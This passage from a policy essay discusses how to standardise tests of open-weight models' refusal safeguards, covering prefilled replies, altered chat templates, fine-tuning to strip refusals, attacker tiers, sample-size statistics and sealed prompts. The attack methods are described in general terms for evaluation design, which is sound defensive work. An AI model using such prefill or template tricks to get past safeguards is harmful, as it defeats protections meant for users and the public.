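Casual misuse is harder to judge. Until a copy without safeguards is available, the list seems to measure what someone with no skill and a passing bad idea could do, since that person might try a prefill but would never fine-tune a model. Once such a copy is available, the same person can download it about as easily as the original, so the list matters mainly before then, or on hosted services that accept prefills and offer only the original weights. It also matters for harms that need no special capability, such as abusive messages. Nearly any model can write these once its refusals are gone, so a worst-case test would give almost every model the same result, while a list could show which models resist longest.

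The list is most clearly useful to people who want the safeguards to work. A company that builds a tutoring service on an open model may use a broken template without noticing, as the errors reported in gpt-oss-120b's template suggest is possible. It may also drop a safety prompt or let its own software write the start of each reply. The company doesn't want a model with its safeguards removed, and a worst-case test doesn't show whether refusals will hold in its set-up. Tse and colleagues point to a related accident, in which companies weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A list limited to prompts and templates would miss that, so a test meant for these companies should also include ordinary fine-tuning.

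Accidents of this kind are a better reason for a general product standard than for guidance on severe misuse. A tutoring service that sometimes answers questions it should refuse is a real problem, but it rarely helps anyone build a biological weapon. NIST's draft and the EU code's safety chapter concentrate on the gravest risks, so such accidents are a weaker reason for them to require the list.

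A small developer that can't fine-tune well may make one clumsy attempt, damage the model's abilities along with its refusals, and record a falsely reassuring score. If a prefill from the list brings out accurate, dangerous answers, the developer has learned that the model is dangerous using only some computing time. If nothing on the list works, it has learned very little, because a better-equipped attacker may still succeed. An outside evaluator with the right equipment would be better, if the developer can find one.

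### An experiment that would decide it

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers when EU law can justify requiring a particular evaluation, which depends partly on whether a less burdensome one would be equally effective. The paper recommends that researchers document and compare the effectiveness and burden of their tests. A comparison of the list with fine-tuning would have to cover both effectiveness and burden.

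A study could start with about 20 open-weight models of different sizes, including several with defences against fine-tuning. Researchers would run the list of test configurations on the released weights, fine-tune each model to remove its safeguards at budgets such as $50, $5,000 and $500,000, and run the list again on the altered versions. They would use harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, and grade the answers for correctness so that fluent but wrong answers wouldn't count. Then they would count the models for which the best listed configuration beat the best fine-tuned version by more than the noise. If that happened for none of them, a regulator could drop the list wherever a competent worst-case test exists. If it happened only for the hardened models, the list would be needed only for those. If it also happened often at $50 but rarely at $500,000, the list would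 be a sensible requirement for developers with small budgets.

The first part mostly requires money, since *TamperBench* has already run nine attacks on a similar number of models. Testing at the largest budget would probably require a government institute or a big developer.

A second part would examine ordinary use, which fine-tuning tests cannot settle. Researchers would ask working developers to build small applications on the released weights, record the templates, prompts and settings they used, including any mistakes, and measure how often the applications gave harmful replies to typical users. They would then check whether results on the list predicted those rates better than the default test alone. The study would need at least twenty models, because even with twenty, a correlation must reach about 0.44 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the list predicted no better than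 the default test, it would lose its best remaining justification for ordinary deployers too.

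## How common test conditions could be written into a standard

A regulator could adopt a required list of configurations, a worst-case test or both. Either approach needs a test description exact enough that two laboratories get about the same result from the same model. Neither NIST's misuse draft nor the EU code provides one, but drafters elsewhere have worked out parts of it.

### What two laboratories would have to share

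A model's name doesn't identify exactly what someone tested. The developer may correct the chat template after release, so two testers who both report "gpt-oss-120b, default settings" may have used different templates. Hashes would reveal the difference. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Drafters could require testers to report hashes for the weights, tokenizer and template, plus the numerical precision and the name and version of the software that ran the model. CAISI's use of an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 shows why testers should report precision.

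Testers would also have to record the model's exact input. The system message in gpt-oss contains the date, so a test repeated on another day has a different input unless the testers fix the date. The record would need to include the token numbers, because the same text can produce different tokens. Depending on a setting, the software may convert a template marker into the special token used in training or split it up as ordinary text.

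The system prompt is easy to specify because the tester can print it or state that there was none. Prefills are harder, because "prefilled reply" could mean text in the reasoning, in the visible answer or partway through either. A usable definition of a class of prefills would give their position and maximum length, and state whether the tester wrote them for the particular request and whether the model could reason before answering. The standard could omit the prefills' exact wording.

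Sampling settings include temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and the maximum length of a reply. A tester who cuts replies off after 50 tokens may record a compliant opening without learning whether anything useful followed. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. A standard therefore has to define reproduction as getting the same rate within a stated margin, rather than the same text twice.

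A standard that sets the number of replies per prompt also needs a rule for combining them. The two hypothetical companies that reported 3 percent and 46 percent for identical models differed only in how they combined replies. Drafters could have every tester report both the share of all replies that were harmful and the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply, so that readers could compare the two companies' results.

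Network members recommend in their guide that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same across models, while prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This approach suits open-weight testing. A standard could let testers adapt the prompts to each model in capability tests. For safeguard tests, it could fix the type of prefill and the number of replies but leave the wording to the tester.

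Testers who choose their own wording need a separate development set, as NIST advises for cyberattack tests. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. At those shares, a final set of 200 prompts would need a pool of roughly 700 to 1,000. Network members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say the absolute size of each set matters more, so a smaller pool might be enough.

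The grader and its instructions also need hashes, since rewording the instructions can shift the results. An open-weight grader is safer because a company can withdraw a hosted one, and then nobody could repeat the scoring. If testers keep all replies, they can rescore them whenever the grader changes, without running the model again.

A standard would also have to define what counts as a failure, which can be hard. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions with both good and bad uses, which Scale AI unveiled on 28 October 2026. (CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the new name for CAISI.) Scale tested about 30 models and found that the models mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Such an answer could be counted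 as a failure of safeguards or as ordinary help, so two laboratories with different definitions would get very different failure rates from the same replies.

The last element is the access, time, money, skill and data available to the attacker whom the testers imitate. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model withstood attacks for an afternoon or a month.

The table sets these elements beside the network's guide, which comes closer to a complete record than NIST's misuse draft or the EU code.

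| Element | What a standard would fix | What the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash, precision, software | Model version, provider, known serving details such as rounding |
| Chat template | Hash, or a defined alteration | Prompt templates |
| Input | Token numbers, with a fixed date | Full logs, including inputs |
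| System prompt | Exact text, or none | Not named separately |
| Prefill | Class, position, maximum length | Not named |
| Sampling | All settings and reply length | Temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort |
| Attempts | Replies per prompt and how to combine them | Number of trials and the method of combining them |
| Filters | On or off, with versions | Whether safeguards are on, and any jailbreaks tried |
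| Grader | Hash, instructions, definition of failure | Scoring configuration and the grader's logs |
| Attacker | Access, time, money, skill | Not covered |

The gaps mostly concern safeguards, because network members put safeguard and red-team testing outside the guide's scope. The guide does cover one problem that open weights make more likely, which is that a tester running a model on private machines may serve it incorrectly, for instance with a misconfigured chat template. It recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

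### Thirty-six conditions, seven, or something between

Suppose drafters choose four settings that a downloader can change in seconds. The system prompt can be the developer's own, absent, or written by the tester to encourage compliance. The template can be as shipped, altered in a defined way, or missing. The prefill is absent or belongs to one defined class. Sampling follows the recommended settings or uses a higher temperature. The full grid has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conditions. With 200 prompts and 5 replies to each prompt, the tester generates 36 × 200 × 5 = 36,000 replies. Working alone, Larsen generated about twice as many, although on small models.

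A smaller plan starts from the defaults and changes one thing at a time. It tests the default condition, two other system prompts, two other templates, one prefill and one other sampling setting. That makes 7 conditions and 7,000 replies, about a fifth of the full grid.

Testing one change at a time misses interactions, where two changes together do more than either one would suggest. For example, a model might give harmful replies 2 percent of the time under the defaults, 5 percent without its system prompt, 8 percent with a prefill and 50 percent with both changes. One-at-a-time testing would report 8 percent as the worst result, but an attacker could make both changes. One real case is gpt-oss-120b, which resisted the strongest prefill on AdvBench until the testers also skipped its reasoning.

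Software testers use a compromise called pairwise testing, which picks a small set of conditions so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Nine conditions are enough for this grid.

| | System prompt | Template | Prefill | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's | Shipped | None | Recommended |
| 2 | Developer's | Altered | Yes | Higher temperature |
| 3 | Developer's | Missing | Yes | Recommended |
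| 4 | None | Shipped | Yes | Recommended |
| 5 | None | Altered | Yes | Recommended |
| 6 | None | Missing | None | Higher temperature |
| 7 | Tester's | Shipped | Yes | Higher temperature |
| 8 | Tester's | Altered | None | Recommended |
| 9 | Tester's | Missing | Yes | Recommended |

These nine conditions need 9,000 replies, only 2,000 more than the one-at-a-time plan, and condition 4 would have revealed the imaginary model's 50 percent. But if condition 7 fails, the tester can't tell which of its three changes was responsible. The set also has no condition that adds only a prefill, which the evidence suggests is the most informative single test. Running both plans solves these problems. They share only the default condition, so together they have 15 conditions and need 15,000 replies, well under half as many as the grid.

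The size of the full grid can also vary. Raw completion has no slot for a system prompt, so drafters might drop that variable wherever the template is missing, which would reduce the total from 36 conditions to 28. For a model that reasons before it answers, they would probably want separate prefills for the reasoning and the answer, which would increase the total from 36 to 54.

Testing more conditions creates more chances for error. Each prompt gets 180 replies across the full grid, so the grader's false flags add up faster, and someone has to read the flagged replies before counting failures by prompt. Selecting the condition with the highest measured failure rate also tends to overstate that condition's true rate. Suppose all 36 conditions had a true failure rate of 5 percent, and a tester measured each on 200 independent replies. The highest measured rate would typically be about 8 percent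 by chance alone. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the worst condition on fresh prompts and reporting the second rate.

### What a clean result allows

A developer will often want to report that the model never failed. Suppose the developer tried 200 independent prompts, one reply each, and none produced anything harmful. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 200 clean replies is (1 − p)^200. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5 percent, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. A model with that failure rate would still pass the test about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of clean replies gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful replies.

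A rate that small matters when an attacker can keep trying. A 1.5 percent chance of success per attempt becomes about 78 percent over 100 attempts, compared with 63 percent for a 1 percent chance. A model can therefore get a perfect score on 200 prompts even if an attacker would probably get past it within 100 attempts.

Drawing five replies to each of 200 prompts helps less than it seems to. If all 1,000 replies are clean, the average failure rate on those prompts is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But an attacker will use other prompts. In the extreme case where a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the four extra replies add no information, and the upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts stays at 1.5 percent.

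NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluations, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Its main technique, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates separately how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers. NIST applied the technique to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

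With n prompts and m replies to each, the variance of the measured rate, as an estimate for similar prompts, is B/n + W/(nm), where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. Suppose B is 0.02, W is 0.05 and n is 200. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points with one reply per prompt and 1.2 points with five. More replies per prompt can't bring it below 1.0 point, so reducing it further would require more prompts.

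Drafters could use this arithmetic to tie the size of a test to the claim a developer wants to make. For 100 attempts at a request to have less than a 5 percent chance of producing even one compliant reply, the chance per attempt must be below about 0.05 percent. Showing that by sampling takes some 5,800 replies to that request, none of them compliant. Few developers would do this for every prompt. Developers can compute the probability of a known compliant opening from the logits in a single run, but this leaves out compliant replies that begin differently.

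At minimum, a standard could bar testers from reporting "0 percent" when they observe no failures. They could instead write, in one line, "No failures in 200 prompts, upper limit 1.5 percent per attempt".

### A fixed list, a revised list or tiers of effort

The simplest design lists the conditions in the standard itself. A clause might read: "The tester shall generate five replies to each test prompt under every condition in Annex A, and shall report the result for each condition separately." Anyone can check whether a developer has complied, and results from different years are comparable. A list of settings is less likely to go out of date than a list of particular jailbreaks, but a fixed list still can't cover features that appear after it is published, such as the separate reasoning block that many models now write.

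In the second design, a committee revises the list on a schedule. NIST already updates its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems this way, and puts the year of the edition in the document's number. NIST (2026) released the draft of the latest edition, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. Each revision of the test conditions would make new results hard to compare with old ones unless the committee reran some older models under the new edition. That is easy with open weights, because the old models are still available and haven't changed. The obvious rule is to apply the edition in force when a model is released, though a developer could hurry a release to avoid a stricter edition.

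To speed up the European standards that support the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Updates to a list of test conditions would probably be slow too if each one needed a full committee vote. Drafters could put the stable parts, such as what to record and how to count, in the standard and leave the conditions to a register that a small technical group maintains. The standard wouldn't have to change when the register did, because ISO and IEC standards can cite another document without a date, in which case the latest edition applies.

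The third design sorts tests by the attacker's effort. Drafters could borrow the idea from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment it requires. NIST's misuse draft has a rougher version, in which the developer considers the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds. The tiers below are a sketch, with illustrative budgets.

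| Tier | Attacker | What the tester may do | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who downloads the model | Change the listed settings, draw repeated replies | An hour, $50 |
| 2 | Skilled hobbyist | Use published attack tools, edit the weights without training, run a small fine-tuning job | A week, $5,000 |
| 3 | Funded team | Fine-tune on specialist data, build tools, hire subject experts | Several months, $500,000 |

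The result would be the lowest tier at which testers got accurate, harmful answers. The hypothetical Model A, which answers after a prefill, fails at tier 1. Model B refuses whatever the prompt, but fails at tier 2 or 3, when someone fine-tunes it. Model C lacks the knowledge, so it fails only if the funded team can teach it. This result is more informative than a refusal rate or a single worst-case score because it shows both whether a model can do harm and how hard that is to bring about.

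Tier boundaries are arbitrary, and the effort an attack takes falls over time, because once someone shares a copy of Model B without refusals, a tier 2 or 3 attack becomes a tier 1 attack. A tier rating therefore applies only to the day of release. For severe misuse, where one shared copy may be enough, the developer should base its decision on the highest tier that a plausible attacker could reach. The lower tiers matter more for everyday harms and for companies that build on the model.

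Combining the designs seems better than choosing one. The settings in tier 1 change slowly, so they could be a fixed list. The attack tools in tier 2 need the register because they change every few months. In tier 3, experts are meant to try whatever they think will work, so the standard could fix only their budget, their access and what they must record.

### Public conditions and sealed prompts

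Developers might train to the test, which is a reason to keep the prompts secret, but the conditions can still be public. If a standard specifies "a compliant opening of at most 20 tokens at the start of the visible answer," developers know what to defend against but not which openings will be used.

Official and industry testers already keep test questions secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July (NIST, 2026), runs volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring, so that no one can train on the test. Scale also holds back the DualChem data. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, splits the prompts of its AILuminate safety benchmark into a public practice set and a hidden set for official scores.

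Sealed prompts are harder to manage if developers run the tests themselves, because they see the prompts they use. If a custodian holds 1,000 prompts and draws 200 at random for each test, a developer that tests five models will have seen about 67 percent of the pool. The custodian would have to retire used prompts and write new ones, which costs money when experts must write them.

A better option for open-weight models is for the developer to give the custodian the weights before release. The custodian can then run the test on its own machines, so the developer never sees a prompt. Testers of closed models usually have to send every prompt through the provider's servers. The developer has to trust the custodian not to leak the unreleased model, but if it is about to publish the weights anyway, a leak would end its exclusivity only days or weeks early.

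Secrecy also makes results harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts. The custodian could publish a hash of the sealed file at the time of the test and release the less sensitive prompts after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that these were the prompts used and rerun the test on the same weights. Prompts about weapons would have to stay sealed, so only a second trusted laboratory could check those results.

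A standard could also identify an attack by citing its entry in the taxonomy that NIST is revising, instead of printing a working example. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the model's life, and has an index for precise references. The new edition concentrates on attacks on AI agents, so drafters would have to check that it has an entry for each departure on their list, including a rewritten template and a prefilled reply.

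### Where such a standard could come from

NIST's work on benchmarks is the most natural starting point in the United States. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary draft has nine practices, from defining an evaluation's purpose to reporting its results. They include documenting the settings, checking how sensitive results are to the prompt and considering the release of transcripts. The draft already treats the number of trials per question as a setting to choose.

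Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option, and to have evaluators systematically vary the inputs and the environment. It reports that in more than 500 runs of 14 frontier models, agents often gave different outcomes when they repeated the same task, and could fail when an instruction was merely reworded. These requests come close to a grid of test conditions, though for reliability and not for resistance to attack. The Box Commons, a little-known group that works on credentials for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or how to use the results for certification. A standard for pre-release tests would need guidance on both.

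No final version of AI 800-2 appears to have been published, and the network's July 2026 guide still cites the initial draft. In January, CAISI said that it expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation, which could have included safeguard tests. The next to appear, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is instead about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses.) It is a draft dated 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. It is numbered SP 2400-801, so a final version of AI 800-2 may also come out under a new number.

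Another NIST document, the draft of AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. Such assessments make sense for a hospital or a bank that wants to know whether a system suits its work, but they don't help a reader compare two open-weight models. A developer could also cite the draft to defend a test that nobody else runs.

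The international network could take up safeguard tests next. Its guide leaves the possibility open for future publications, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that members have also published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Unlike a drafting committee, the members can run the tests themselves and compare results. In other fields, a standards body often sends identical samples to several laboratories before it publishes a test method, to learn how far their results differ. The institutes ran their first joint test in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and could run another using the 15 conditions above. If their results differed by 2 points, a 10-point difference between two developers' models would probably reflect a real difference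 between the models, but if they differed by 15, the conditions would need to be described more precisely.

An international standard would come from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. It has been working on a series of AI testing standards, numbered 42119, with a planned part on red teaming. That part would be the obvious place for attacker tiers and prefill classes, but it's unclear how far it has got. NIST has proposed a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, an early text for standards bodies to work from. The draft's outline, open for comment until September 2025, described an overarching framework to fit alongside current and future ISO/IEC testing standards, so the details of test conditions would still have to come from those standards.

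European standards would carry the most legal weight. If the European Commission accepts a harmonised standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching legal duties. CEN and CENELEC jointly run JTC 21, the committee for AI. Experts can work at the European and international levels at once because national bodies take part in both JTC 21 and SC 42. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describes this arrangement for Luxembourg.

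The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), however, describes JTC 21's standards as support for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and not for its duties on general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one of these standards, EN 18286:2026, was adopted on 12 July and entered into force on 14 October. It covers how a company manages quality, not test details such as the contents of a prompt. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the rest of the package available by the end of 2026. Standard test conditions for open-weight models would probably need a new request from the Commission, and then years of drafting.

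A reporting standard could arrive much sooner, because nobody would have to agree on which conditions to require. STREAM, published in 2025, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. It covers how testers elicited the model and graded its answers. Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo have proposed PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting what happened, because they see no generally established method for conducting AI evaluations. Registration would help with grids of conditions in particular, because a tester who has to name the 15 conditions beforehand can't run 36 and publish the mildest.

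The elements in the first table could be added to either protocol as a one-page form. A developer could still leave the prefill row blank, but readers would see that nobody had tested prefilling.
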